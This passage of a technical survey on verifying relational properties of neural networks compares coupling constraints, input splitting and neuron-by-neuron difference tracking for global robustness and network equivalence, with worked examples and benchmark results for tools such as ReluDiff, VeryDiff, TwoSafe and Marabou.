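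| x′ = x + t, projected into the domain | 0.87 |
| Linear constraints, or halo encoding | 0.7 |
| True maximum | 0.2 |

### What the constraint recovers

The bound 2ε + 0.5 is the sum of the true maximum, 2ε, and the relaxation gap of h₂, 0.5. The coupling constraint recovers the 2ε term exactly but does not reduce the 0.5, which is the bound already found for two equal inputs.

| ε | True maximum | Without coupling | With coupling | Remaining overestimate |
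|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 times |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 26 times |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.502 | 251 times |

As ε shrinks, the bound approaches 0.5, so the constraint improves the bound by at most a factor of five. The true maximum goes to zero, so the bound's relative error is still largest for small perturbations.

At ε = 0.1 the bound still improves from a vacuous 2.5 to a non-vacuous 0.7, but this depends on the network having only one unstable neuron per copy.

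The network from Wang and colleagues that appeared in the discussion of interval bounds has two layers of unstable neurons, and there the constraint achieves very little. Any bound of 1.25 or more is vacuous for this network. Linear programming over the triangles of both copies gives 1.44 without the coupling constraint. With it, for ε up to 0.4, the bound is about

1.31 + 0.31ε

or 1.34 at ε = 0.1. This is vacuous, and so is the 1.31 that remains when the two inputs are equal.

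The pair x = (0.7, 0.35) and x′ = (0.6, 0.35) shows how this happens. The true outputs are 0.875 and 0.725. In the first copy, the relaxation lets h₁ rise from 0.875 to 1.19, and the final ReLU then lets the output rise to 1.34. In the second copy, the relaxation lets h₂′ rise from 0.05 to 0.775, which cancels h₁′ and brings the output down to 0. The relaxed outputs therefore differ by 1.34, while the true outputs differ by 0.15 and the inputs by only 0.1.

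Wang and colleagues give the same explanation. They call this arrangement the basic twin-network encoding because it connects the copies only at the input and the output, and they say it loses the distance between the copies in the hidden layers. But their printed result for the linear program, [−2.85, 1.5], cannot be right, because their own output range of [0, 1.44] means that no difference can exceed 1.44.

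### Splitting without losing pairs

The constant shrinks when the verifier splits the domain into smaller regions, because the relaxation gaps shrink with them. For a single run, a cut at x₁ = 0.5 misses no inputs, since every input lies on one side or the other. For pairs, the verifier must also check the case where the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the cut. If it checks only the cases with both inputs on the left or both on the right, it misses the pair (0.45, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.2), for example.

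The omission can lead the verifier to conclude wrongly that nearby inputs always receive the same label. For example, if a classifier changes its label exactly at x₁ = 0.5, each half contains only one label, apart from ties on the cut itself, so both checks succeed.

Numerical bounds are affected a little less. The straight line between two inputs on opposite sides crosses the cut at a point within ε of both. By the triangle inequality, their outputs differ by at most the sum of the true maxima for the two halves, so a single cut can miss at most half of the true difference. Repeated cuts can miss much more. If the verifier divides the example's domain into squares of side 0.05 and always places both inputs in the same square, the outputs differ by at most 0.1, whereas the true maximum at ε = 0.1 is 0.2.

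Athavale and colleagues (2024) discuss two fairness verifiers that divide the input space by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. This is justified if inputs from different categories never count as close. Otherwise, the method misses any violation between two such inputs.

One sound alternative is to cut only the first input and use the coupling constraint to bound the second. If x₁ ≤ 0.5, then x₁′ ≤ 0.6, and if x₁ ≥ 0.5, then x₁′ ≥ 0.4. Another is to cut both inputs but keep all four combinations. The two mixed combinations are small, since one input must lie in [0.4, 0.5] and the other in [0.5, 0.6]. By symmetry, the verifier needs to check only one of them.

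Athavale and colleagues split the error symbols instead of the inputs. To split a symbol with coefficient a, they halve the coefficient and move the centre of the expression down by a/2 for one half and up by a/2 for the other. They do this in all three expressions, for x, x′ and x − x′. This is equivalent to restricting the symbol to [−1, 0] or [0, 1]. Every permitted pair corresponds to some value of the symbol that lies in at least one of these ranges, so the split loses no pairs.

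Splitting the shared symbol of x₁ in the example gives one case where x₁ and x₁′ both lie in [0, 0.55] and another where both lie in [0.45, 1]. The two intervals overlap by ε. The pair that the naive cut missed has its midpoint at 0.5, where e = 0, so both cases include it.

The overlap costs little precision. After one split, the bounds at ε = 0.1 are:

| Split | Sound? | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.7 |
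| Both inputs cut at 0.5, mixed pairs ignored | No | 0.533 |
| Only x₁ cut, x₁′ follows from the constraint | Yes | 0.575 |
| Shared symbol split | Yes | 0.555 |

Splitting the shared symbols of both inputs three times each produces 64 cases, in which each input coordinate has a range of width 0.2125. The bound falls to 0.31, compared with 0.8 from interval bounds on 81 overlapping squares of nearly the same width.

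Further splits of the shared symbols alone cannot reach the true maximum. They fix the anchor more precisely, but each input can still move by ε/2 around it, so the range of each coordinate never becomes narrower than ε. Where the anchor has x₁ = x₂, the input of h₂ still ranges over [−ε, ε], which leaves a relaxation gap of ε/2. The bound therefore approaches 2.5ε, or 0.25 at ε = 0.1, which is 1.25 times the true maximum for every ε. Splitting thus removes the dependence on small ε that remained with the coupling constraint, but it requires many more cases.

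To go below 2.5ε, the verifier must also split the private symbols. For example, restricting p to [−1, 0] limits x − x′ to [−0.1, 0.05]. The tool splits the symbol with the largest estimated influence on the output. Shared symbols usually have much larger coefficients than private ones, so Athavale and colleagues rescale the estimates before comparing them.

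## Tracking differences neuron by neuron

With the coupling constraint, linear bounds on the example network gave 2ε + 0.5. The 0.5 comes from relaxing h₂ and its twin separately, and difference tracking removes it. The verifier still bounds each copy, but it also bounds the difference between each neuron and its twin, layer by layer, starting from the difference between the inputs. The network and the set of input pairs stay the same, so any improvement in the bound is precision that was lost by treating the copies separately.

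### Two rules for differences

Each layer applies weights and then a ReLU, and the verifier needs a rule for each step.

The rule for weights is the identity that earlier separated global robustness from equivalence checking. If d is the difference between the values that enter a layer, the difference just before the ReLU is

W₁d + (W₁ − W₂)x′ + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term is the old difference times the weights, and the second is the weight difference times the values in the second copy. For global robustness, only the first term remains. In the example network, the inputs to h₁ and its twin differ by Δ₁ + Δ₂, and those to h₂ and its twin by Δ₁ − Δ₂. Both differences lie in [−2ε, 2ε].

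For a ReLU, the output difference lies between 0 and the input difference. If s ≥ s′, then ReLU(s) is at least ReLU(s′) because ReLU never decreases, and it exceeds ReLU(s′) by at most s − s′ because the slope of ReLU never exceeds 1. If s < s′, the same argument works with the two swapped. For example, the inputs 0.15 and −0.05 differ by 0.2, and their outputs differ by 0.15.

These rules give a useful bound even with plain intervals. The differences at h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2ε, so the outputs differ by at most 4ε. At ε = 0.1 this bound is 0.4, whereas linear bounds on separately relaxed copies gave 0.7.

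In the rounding example, where the weight −1 became −0.9, the inputs are equal, so the first term is zero at the first layer. The weight difference contributes 0.1x₂, which lies in [0, 0.1]. The ReLU rule keeps the output difference in the same interval, and h₁ contributes nothing. The result, [0, 0.1], is exact, whereas linear bounds on separate copies gave [−0.5, 0.53].

If two identical networks receive the same input, the difference between corresponding neurons is zero at every layer. This is why ReluDiff could show so quickly that a network equals itself.

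The verifier still needs bounds on each copy, because they can sharpen the ReLU rule. The difference passes through unchanged if both neurons are always active and becomes zero if both are always inactive. Each neuron can be active, inactive or unstable, so a pair has nine possible combinations, and Paulsen and colleagues give a rule for each. In global robustness, only three occur before any splitting, because both copies range over the same domain, so matching neurons have the same bounds.

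ReluDiff's published algorithm applied the ReLU rule only in part. When the input difference between two unstable neurons could be positive or negative, the algorithm used the neuron's own largest value as the upper limit. In the example, this would be 1 instead of 0.2. A footnote gives the tighter limit, which Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved when they submitted the paper.

### A linear relaxation of the difference

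The bound of 4ε adds the largest differences at h₁ and h₂, which cannot occur together. The difference at h₁ is largest when Δ₁ = Δ₂ = ε, but the difference at h₂ is largest when Δ₁ = ε and Δ₂ = −ε. Linear expressions in Δ₁ and Δ₂ can capture part of this incompatibility.

Let z be the difference between the outputs of two unstable neurons, and let their input difference d lie in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The ReLU rule says that

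min(0, d) ≤ z ≤ max(0, d)

The upper limit, max(0, d), is just ReLU(d). The straight line that bounds an ordinary unstable ReLU from above therefore works here too, with d in place of the neuron's input:

z ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

The lower limit is the mirror image, −ReLU(−d), which gives

z ≥ −l(d − u)/(u − l)

Paulsen and Wang introduced these two lines in NeuroDiff. At d = 0, the true difference is 0 and each line is off by −ul/(u − l). This is the formula for the relaxation gap, except that l and u now bound the difference between two neurons instead of the input to one. The gap is therefore small when the two neurons always have similar values, however widely those values vary.

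For h₂ and its twin, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so

(Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 − ε ≤ h₂ − h₂′ ≤ (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 + ε

Adding the exact difference at h₁ gives

g ≤ (Δ₁ + Δ₂) + (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 + ε = 1.5Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂ + ε ≤ 3ε

At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.3. Unlike 2ε + 0.5, it goes to zero with ε:

| ε | True maximum | Separate relaxation | Difference intervals | Linear difference bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
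| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.502 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The bound now overestimates by a factor of 1.5 for every ε in the table. At ε = 0.1, it is slightly below 0.31, the bound that separate relaxation needed 64 cases to reach.

The remaining error appears at the same pair as before, x = (0.6, 0.6) and x′ = (0.5, 0.5). Both copies of h₂ are 0 there, but the new upper line still allows them to differ by ε. No convex relaxation of the pair in terms of s and s′ can avoid this, because it must include every average of real cases. At ε = 0.1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give h₂ values of 1 and 0.8, a difference of 0.2. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9) give a difference of 0. Averaging these two cases gives s = s′ = 0 and a difference of 0.1, which equals ε.

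When ε is above 0.5, 2ε + 0.5 is less than 3ε, so separate relaxation gives the tighter bound. A verifier that tracks differences has both bounds and can use the smaller one.

The improvement is larger for the network from Wang and colleagues, with its two layers of unstable neurons. Separate relaxation gave a vacuous bound of 1.34 there at ε = 0.1. With tracking, the input differences at the two hidden neurons are Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂ and −0.5Δ₁ + Δ₂, which both lie in [−1.5ε, 1.5ε]. Each relaxation then adds an error of 0.75ε, and the difference that enters the last ReLU is at most

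0.5(1.5Δ₁ − 0.5Δ₂) + 1.5ε ≤ 2.5ε

The last ReLU cannot enlarge it, so the output difference is at most 0.25. The true maximum is 0.2.

### Errors in later layers

A ReLU never increases the largest possible difference, but weights can. With plain difference intervals, each layer multiplies the bounds by the absolute values of its weights. If every layer doubles the bounds, ten layers multiply the original ε by 1,024. The bound still shrinks to zero as ε does, but for a given ε it can be too loose to be useful on a deep network.

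Linear expressions slow this growth because terms can cancel. Relaxation errors can cancel too if the verifier represents each one with its own variable. Suppose an error at one neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, and the output subtracts one of these from the other. The two contributions partly cancel if the verifier has introduced a variable for the uncertain difference, but they add up if it has replaced the error with an interval. Zonotopes allow this cancellation automatically because each error symbol stays in the expressions for later layers. In the zonotope rule of Teuber and colleagues, a pair of unstable neurons adds one new symbol to the difference. In the example, this symbol has a coefficient of ε and takes the place of two independent symbols, each with a coefficient of 0.25.

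On Paulsen and Wang's small rounded network, plain difference intervals give [−3.11, 2.56] and linear difference bounds give [−1.97, 1.42]. Representing one uncertain difference with its own variable tightens the linear bounds to [−1.65, 1.18].

Paulsen and Wang also measured both techniques on the digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons and its 16-bit copy. The figures are the average bounds on the output difference after a single pass, without splitting:

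| Method | All pixels vary by 3 grey levels | All pixels vary by 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Difference intervals | 0.59 | 3.80 |
| With linear relaxation | 0.42 | 2.39 |
| With named differences | 0.43 | 3.77 |
| With both | 0.20 | 1.30 |

Named differences alone achieve almost nothing for perturbations of 8 grey levels. Paulsen and Wang inspected their results and found that the technique works well when much of the network is already stable, which is less often true for larger perturbations. It helps far more when linear relaxation has preserved some symbolic information for the named differences to carry forward.

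Two other methods link the copies at hidden layers. Wang and colleagues (2022) use an interleaved encoding, which adds the distances between matching hidden neurons to an optimisation problem. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) introduces RACoon, which tunes the relaxation slopes of several runs jointly so that the bounds suit the relational property instead of each run on its own.

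### The first benchmarks

ReluDiff was the first tool to apply difference tracking to neural networks. In 2020, Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 842 properties of 49 networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition. They compared each network with a 16-bit copy of itself. They also ran ReluVal and DeepPoly on the merged pair, and allowed each tool 30 minutes per property.

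| Benchmark | Properties | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, all pixels vary slightly | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, three pixels vary fully | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity recognition | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total proved | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

The tools hardly differ when only three pixels vary, so almost all of ReluDiff's lead comes from tests in which every input varies. Most of its own failures were on the largest digit classifier with all pixels varying, where it proved only 22 of 100 properties before time ran out.

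Tighter bounds also reduced splitting. For one ACAS Xu property, checked on 42 networks, ReluDiff examined about 66,000 subregions in 47 seconds, while ReluVal examined more than 66 million in over six hours.

These totals don't isolate the effect of tracking, because the tools differ in other ways. DeepPoly does not split the input region. ReluVal does, but it chooses splits by their influence on the output, while ReluDiff chooses them by their influence on the output difference. Shortening weights to 16 bits also changes a network very little, which favors ReluDiff because it relies on small differences.

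### The same tool with and without tracking

Teuber and colleagues ran a more direct comparison using two versions of their zonotope tool, VeryDiff. One version tracks differences, while the other, otherwise identical, subtracts the two output zonotopes at the end. They tried to prove two kinds of equivalence between networks before and after pruning, with a limit of two minutes per query. Numerical equivalence requires each output to differ between the two networks by no more than a set tolerance, 0.05 for ACAS Xu and 1 for digits. Top-class equivalence requires both networks to choose the same label.

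| Equivalence | Benchmark | Proved with tracking | Proved without | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 | 0.8 |
| Numerical | Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 352 | 23 | 0.9 |
| Numerical | Digits, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 | 5.1 |
| Top-class | Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 885 | 895 | 0.8 |
| Top-class | Digits, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 | 0.8 |

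The speedups cover only queries that both versions solved, and a value below 1 means that tracking made the tool slower.

Tracking had the largest effect on the digit networks with 5% of their neurons pruned, where it increased the number of proofs of numerical equivalence by 1,430%. The median speedup of 0.9 doesn't reflect this gain because it leaves out the several hundred queries that only the tracking version could prove. Most of these had larger input regions, on which the version without tracking failed completely.

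Tracking made almost no difference for ACAS Xu. These networks have only five inputs, compared with 784 for the digit networks, so splitting can probably make the subregions small enough for separate bounds to work. The main effect of tracking is then the extra computation, which lengthened the typical run by about a quarter.

### Agreement on the top class

Teuber and colleagues point out that numerical bounds alone cannot guarantee top-class equivalence. For this property, tracking differences reduced the number of proofs on both digit benchmarks. It also reduced the number of counterexamples found, from 74 to 53 on the first and from 152 to 131 on the second. The extra computation left less time for splitting, and the tighter difference bounds did not make up for the lost time.

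The reason is easiest to see with margins. For two classes k and j, let m₁ be the score of k minus the score of j in the first network, and let m₂ be the same margin in the second. If the first network prefers k, then m₁ ≥ 0, and the verifier has to prove m₂ ≥ 0. Suppose tracking shows that m₁ − m₂ is at most t. Then

m₂ ≥ m₁ − t ≥ −t

This proves nothing about the label unless t is zero or negative. For example, an input near the first network's decision boundary may have m₁ = 0.02, and with t = 0.1 the second margin could be −0.08. A smaller positive t narrows the band around the boundary where the label is uncertain, but does not eliminate it.

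Teuber and colleagues make the same argument geometrically. They draw the region of outputs each network can reach and a third region for the difference between them. Subtracting the difference region from the first network's full output region gives an area that can extend beyond the second network's region, so the difference bound adds no information. If the first network's relevant output is at least 0.6, the resulting area stays positive and the bound becomes useful. Top-class equivalence instead places the same condition, a margin of at least 0, on both networks.

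They conclude that if the difference bound allows the margin to fall, difference tracking cannot help with top-class equivalence, whatever kind of bounds the verifier uses. The argument does not depend on zonotopes, so the limit applies to any method that uses only the range of the difference.

However, the claim is too broad for methods that keep the difference as an expression. Suppose m₁ = h₂ − 0.25 in the first network, and the second network multiplies its last weights and bias by 1.1, so that m₂ = 1.1m₁ and the labels always agree. The difference m₁ − m₂ ranges from −0.075 to 0.025, so when m₁ ≥ 0, the range alone proves only that m₂ ≥ −0.025. But the weight rule gives the difference as a fixed multiple of m₂, so the verifier can recover m₁ = m₂/1.1 and prove that m₂ ≥ 0 whenever m₁ ≥ 0. Separate relaxation cannot prove this, because at x₁ = x₂ it allows h₂ = 0.5 in one copy and 0 in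 the other.

Pruned networks rarely have such a simple relationship, and the experiments support the explanation of Teuber and colleagues in ordinary cases.

### Why a confidence margin helps

The argument also suggests a remedy, which is to require agreement only where the first network is confident. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. If class k has confidence of at least c, its exponential is at least c/(1 − c) times that of any other class. Taking logarithms gives

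m₁ ≥ ln(c/(1 − c))

The required margin is 0 at a confidence of 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. The second network's margin only has to be at least 0, so a difference bound of up to 2.2 is now enough at a confidence of 0.9. For example, if every score changes by less than 1, the margin changes by less than 2, and the label cannot change.

The margin condition is equivalent to the confidence condition when there are two classes, but weaker when there are more. In a network with five classes, an output can satisfy the margin for a confidence threshold of 0.9 when its actual confidence is only 0.69. The verifier then checks more inputs than the property covers, which is sound but can produce false counterexamples.

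Teuber and colleagues tested this property on small networks intended to classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They ran 1,600 queries with a limit of ten minutes each and found real counterexamples for 1,427. They proved 77 of the remaining queries with tracking and 73 without it. Tracking mainly improved speed, and the speedup reached a factor of 677 at a confidence of 0.99.

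In one query, VeryDiff compared a network with two layers of 20 neurons to a version that had 10% of its neurons removed and was then trained further. With tracking, it took five minutes to prove agreement at a confidence of 0.9. Without tracking, it made four times as many splits in ten minutes and covered only 19% of the input space.

The speedups shrink as the required confidence approaches 1, because fewer inputs qualify and separate bounds are often good enough for those that do. All three queries that only the version without tracking could prove required a confidence of 0.9999999. As the confidence falls towards 0.5, the property becomes ordinary top-class equivalence. Teuber and colleagues therefore conjecture that tracking helps most somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

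The same reasoning applies to global robustness. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a definition that counts a change of label as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. With a threshold of 80%, a picture's label may change from "dog" at 95% to "cat" at 60% without violating it. Under their earlier definition, one confident input was enough for a violation. For a confidence threshold c, a violation of the new definition requires the margin to fall from at least ln(c/(1 − c)) to at most −ln(c/(1 − c)). At c = 0.9 this is a change of at least about 4.4, so the verifier can rule out violations with a difference bound twice as loose as under the earlier definition.

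### Large weight differences and deep networks

Tracking helps less when the two networks have very different weights. The term (W₁ − W₂)x′ in the weight rule depends on the full range of the neuron values, so a large weight difference produces a wide bound even if both networks had the same neuron values up to that layer. The extreme case is removing a neuron. If pruning deletes h₂ from the example, the output difference is h₂ itself, so tracking has to relax h₂ on its own, as a single-run analysis would.

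Teuber and colleagues measured this effect on networks that classify rice varieties, which they had pruned by 10% to 90% and in some cases retrained. Tracking made the tool more than 100 times faster at the median, and sometimes more than 1,000 times faster, when the absolute weight difference was below 20. The speedup was much smaller for differences above 100. Heavier pruning, pruning in more layers and retraining all increase the weight difference. Tracking can still help after retraining, however, and it more than quadrupled the number of proofs on the retrained digit networks.

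The speedups were also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for networks with two. Deeper networks accumulate more weight differences, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that relaxation errors also build up from layer to layer. They suggest making a network wider instead of deeper if someone plans to verify its equivalence later.

Only the second of these problems affects global robustness, because its two copies have the same weights. Athavale and colleagues built their global robustness tool, TwoSafe, on VeryDiff's propagation method and the halo encoding. They report that it handles networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. The previous best solver for confidence-based global robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. That solver used constraint solving instead of bound propagation, so the comparison does not measure how much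 tracking alone contributes.

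## Splitting cases and exact solvers on composed networks

A verifier can get better bounds through difference tracking, or it can keep the ordinary bounds on the composed network and split the problem into cases until the bounds in each case are tight enough. A ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is fixed, so a search over all combinations of signs recovers all the lost precision. Whether this is practical depends on how many cases the search has to visit.

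### Fixing the signs in the example

The example network has one unstable neuron per copy. These are h₂, with input s = x₁ − x₂, and its twin h₂′, with input s′ = x₁′ − x₂′. Fixing both signs gives four cases, and in each of them g is a linear expression that a linear program can maximise exactly:

| s | s′ | g | Maximum with coupling | Maximum without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₁ − 2x₁′ | 2ε | 2 |
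| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2x₁ − x₁′ − x₂′ | 2ε | 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁′ | 2ε | 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − x₁′ − x₂′ | 2ε | 2 |

In the second row, for instance, x₂′ is at least x₁′, so g is at most 2x₁ − 2x₁′, which the coupling constraint limits to 2ε.

With coupling, the four programs return the true maximum, whereas a single program over the triangles returned 2ε + 0.5. Without coupling, the four programs return 2, the full spread of the outputs, because search removes the relaxation error but not the error from leaving the coupling constraint out of the query.

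Two of the four programs are unnecessary. To maximise g, a solver raises h₂ and lowers h₂′. The triangle's lower limits, h₂′ ≥ 0 and h₂′ ≥ s′, together match ReLU exactly, so only h₂ needs a fixed sign. The same holds for any network with one hidden layer, because the solver pushes one neuron of each twin pair towards its exact lower limit. In deeper networks, a neuron can raise the output through some later neurons and lower it through others, so the solver may have to split both twins.

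Many exact solvers write the cases as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with input s between l and u and output h, a variable a records the sign:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ ua, h ≤ s − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = s, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The four limits then give the triangle relaxation, so the first bound for the example is again 2ε + 0.5. Fixing the variable for h₂ at 0 and then at 1 lowers the bound to 2ε.

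### How many cases remain

With k unstable neurons per copy, the composed network has at most 4ᵏ sign cases. Many of them contain no permitted pair of inputs, especially when ε is small. In the example, s and s′ differ by at most 2ε, so if they have opposite signs, both lie within 2ε of zero.

A larger example is a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, each of which changes sign along a straight line through the domain. If every pair of lines crosses inside the domain and no three meet at one point, the lines cut the domain into 211 regions, each with its own combination of signs.

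| Sign combinations for the two copies | Number |
|---|---|
| All combinations, 4²⁰ | about 1.1 trillion |
| Possible without coupling, 211² | 44,521 |
| Possible with coupling as ε approaches 0 | 1,771 |

The last figure counts only pairs of inputs in the same region or in two regions that touch. There are 211 same-region pairs. The regions share 400 edges, which give 800 pairs because either input can be on either side. Each of the 190 crossings adds 4 pairs of diagonally opposite regions, or 760 in total. A branch-and-bound solver can drop a whole group of impossible combinations, without listing them one by one, as soon as the signs fixed so far contradict each other.

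More inputs weaken this effect. If a network has at least as many inputs as unstable first-layer neurons, there can be a point in the domain where the inputs to all these neurons are zero. If the neurons' weight vectors are also linearly independent, every combination of signs occurs arbitrarily close to that point, so all 4ᵏ cases remain possible for every positive ε. A digit classifier has 784 inputs, so a small ε alone may rule out very few cases.

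Relational queries are in the same complexity class as single-network verification, which is NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved this for finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different labels, and earlier work had shown it for numerical equivalence. Relational queries are harder in practice because they involve more cases.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also divide the input region into smaller boxes. This needs no linear programs and tightens the bounds on every neuron at once. However, if a neuron stays unstable, splitting the input only shrinks its relaxation gap, whereas fixing the neuron's sign removes the gap.

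In the earlier comparison of the example network with itself, a tolerance of 0.01 left 50 squares along the line x₁ = x₂. A tolerance of ω leaves about 1/(2ω) squares, so 0.0001 would leave about 5,000. Splitting on the sign of s, which is the same in both copies here, requires two cases and proves that the difference is exactly 0.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs that affect the neuron. If a neuron has five inputs between 0 and 1, with weights of 1 or −1, a box of side h leaves a gap of up to 5h/4. A tolerance of 0.01 then requires a side of 0.008. If the neuron's boundary runs through the middle of the domain, it cuts through about 700 million boxes of that size. Real tools divide the domain unevenly and stop wherever the bounds suffice, but they still need small boxes where the gap is largest.

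Input splitting also does not guarantee an answer. In the self-comparison, every square on the line leaves a positive bound, so no finite number of squares proves that the difference is zero. VeryDiff splits only the inputs, so Teuber and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

With two separate inputs, the verifier also has to keep pairs that straddle a cut, as described earlier.

### General-purpose verifiers on composed networks

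Early results from Reluplex in 2017 and from the merged networks of Paulsen and colleagues in 2020 were discouraging, but other researchers kept using composition because it lets them apply existing tools.

Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged the pessimistic view in *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (NASA Formal Methods Symposium, NFM 2024). "Approximate conformance" means equivalence up to a tolerance. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar apply the idea to control systems in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*. They consider two neural controllers that steer the same physical system, and reduce the comparison to computing the reachable outputs of one combined network.

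The most informative test of composition with a modern verifier is still the comparison by Teuber and colleagues. Besides α,β-CROWN and VeryDiff, they ran Marabou on the composed networks and two other specialised tools. MILPEquiv solves mixed-integer programs. NNEquiv follows sets of inputs through both networks and relies heavily on linear programming, without tracking differences. The results for numerical equivalence were:

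| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not run | not run |

VeryDiff proved 77 of the confidence-based queries for the particle-jet networks, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries both tools proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 325. For each of the 10 networks where α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee, VeryDiff matched or improved on its confidence threshold. In the three ties, both tools proved agreement only above a confidence of 0.9999999, which covers very few inputs.

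Teuber and colleagues conclude that specialised tools still win when the two networks have similar weights. The totals support this, but they do not show that composition is what holds α,β-CROWN back. The version of VeryDiff without difference tracking provides a useful third point of comparison:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | VeryDiff without tracking | VeryDiff with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 121 | 149 | 150 |
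| Digits | 175 | 23 | 352 |
| Particle jets | 18 | 73 | 77 |

On ACAS Xu and the particle jets, VeryDiff beats α,β-CROWN by nearly the same margin with or without tracking. Its lead there must come mostly from something other than tracking, perhaps from how it splits inputs, since these networks have only 5 and 16 inputs, respectively. Tracking matters a great deal on the digit networks, where α,β-CROWN proved over seven times as many queries as VeryDiff did without tracking, but only about half as many as VeryDiff did with it. Better relaxations and search on the composed network therefore recovered a substantial part of the lost precision.

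Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedups may be exaggerated, though the counts of solved queries are accurate. On the digit benchmark, α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time refining the bounds on individual neurons. The results date from 2024, and the gap may have changed as general verifiers have developed.

#### Finding counterexamples

Composition has a clear advantage when the property is false. α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples on the digit networks, compared with VeryDiff's 62, and NNEquiv found 103 but proved no queries. On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN performed almost equally well. Teuber and colleagues attribute α,β-CROWN's lead to its attack techniques, which search directly for inputs that violate the property.

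Loose bounds do not hinder such a search, because the composed network computes both outputs exactly. A tool can follow the network's gradient towards a larger difference and confirm any violation by running the two networks. VeryDiff settled 414 digit queries and α,β-CROWN settled 285 when proofs and counterexamples are counted together, a narrower gap than for proofs alone. A user who doesn't know whether the property holds could reasonably run an attack on the composed network first and then try a difference-tracking proof.

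### An exact solver for global robustness

The comparisons so far used the same input for both copies. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used their extended version of Marabou to check global robustness and fairness, where the two inputs differ. Marabou cannot express "the labels differ" directly, so they ran a separate query for each possible label of the first input. They note that almost any off-the-shelf verifier could use a similar encoding.

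They tested four small classifiers trained on credit, income, criminal-justice and law-school data. For three of the networks, Marabou proved global robustness at every confidence above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. The network for German credit data had counterexamples at confidences below 0.7. Above 0.75 it was robust even for large differences between the inputs. A binary search took 45 seconds to find this minimum confidence to the nearest 0.05.

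Fairness was harder to verify on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute and a confidence threshold of 0.99, Marabou found a counterexample in 26 seconds. Proving the property at a threshold of 0.999 took it 171 minutes, about 400 times as long. A proof has to cover every case, so the solver cannot stop early as it does when it finds a counterexample.

#### The softmax approximation

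Marabou accepts only piecewise linear functions, so Athavale and colleagues also had to approximate softmax. The confidence in class i can be written as a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = zᵢ − ln(sum of e^(zⱼ) over the other classes j)

Here z lists the scores. With n classes, the logarithm lies between the largest other score and that score plus ln(n − 1). The encoding uses the largest score in its place and replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments. If the segments are accurate to within η, the resulting error in the confidence is at most

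(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2η

The first term is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a network at confidence c, the solver has to prove the property at c minus this error. With five classes and c = 0.9, it must rule out violations at confidences down to about 0.56.

Any violation the method finds in the added range may be spurious for the original property. In the COMPAS case at 0.99, the counterexample's real confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and the method leaves the interval between them undecided.

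#### Comparison with TwoSafe

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues compared this Marabou method with TwoSafe, which tracks differences. They used four networks, 20 combinations of network, ε and confidence, and both their 2024 and their 2026 definitions of robustness. Each of the 40 queries had a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Marabou on the composed network | TwoSafe |
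|---|---|---|
| Proved | 4 | 27 |
| Real counterexample | 0 | 1 |
| Spurious counterexample | 10 | 0 |
| Out of time or memory | 26 | 12 |

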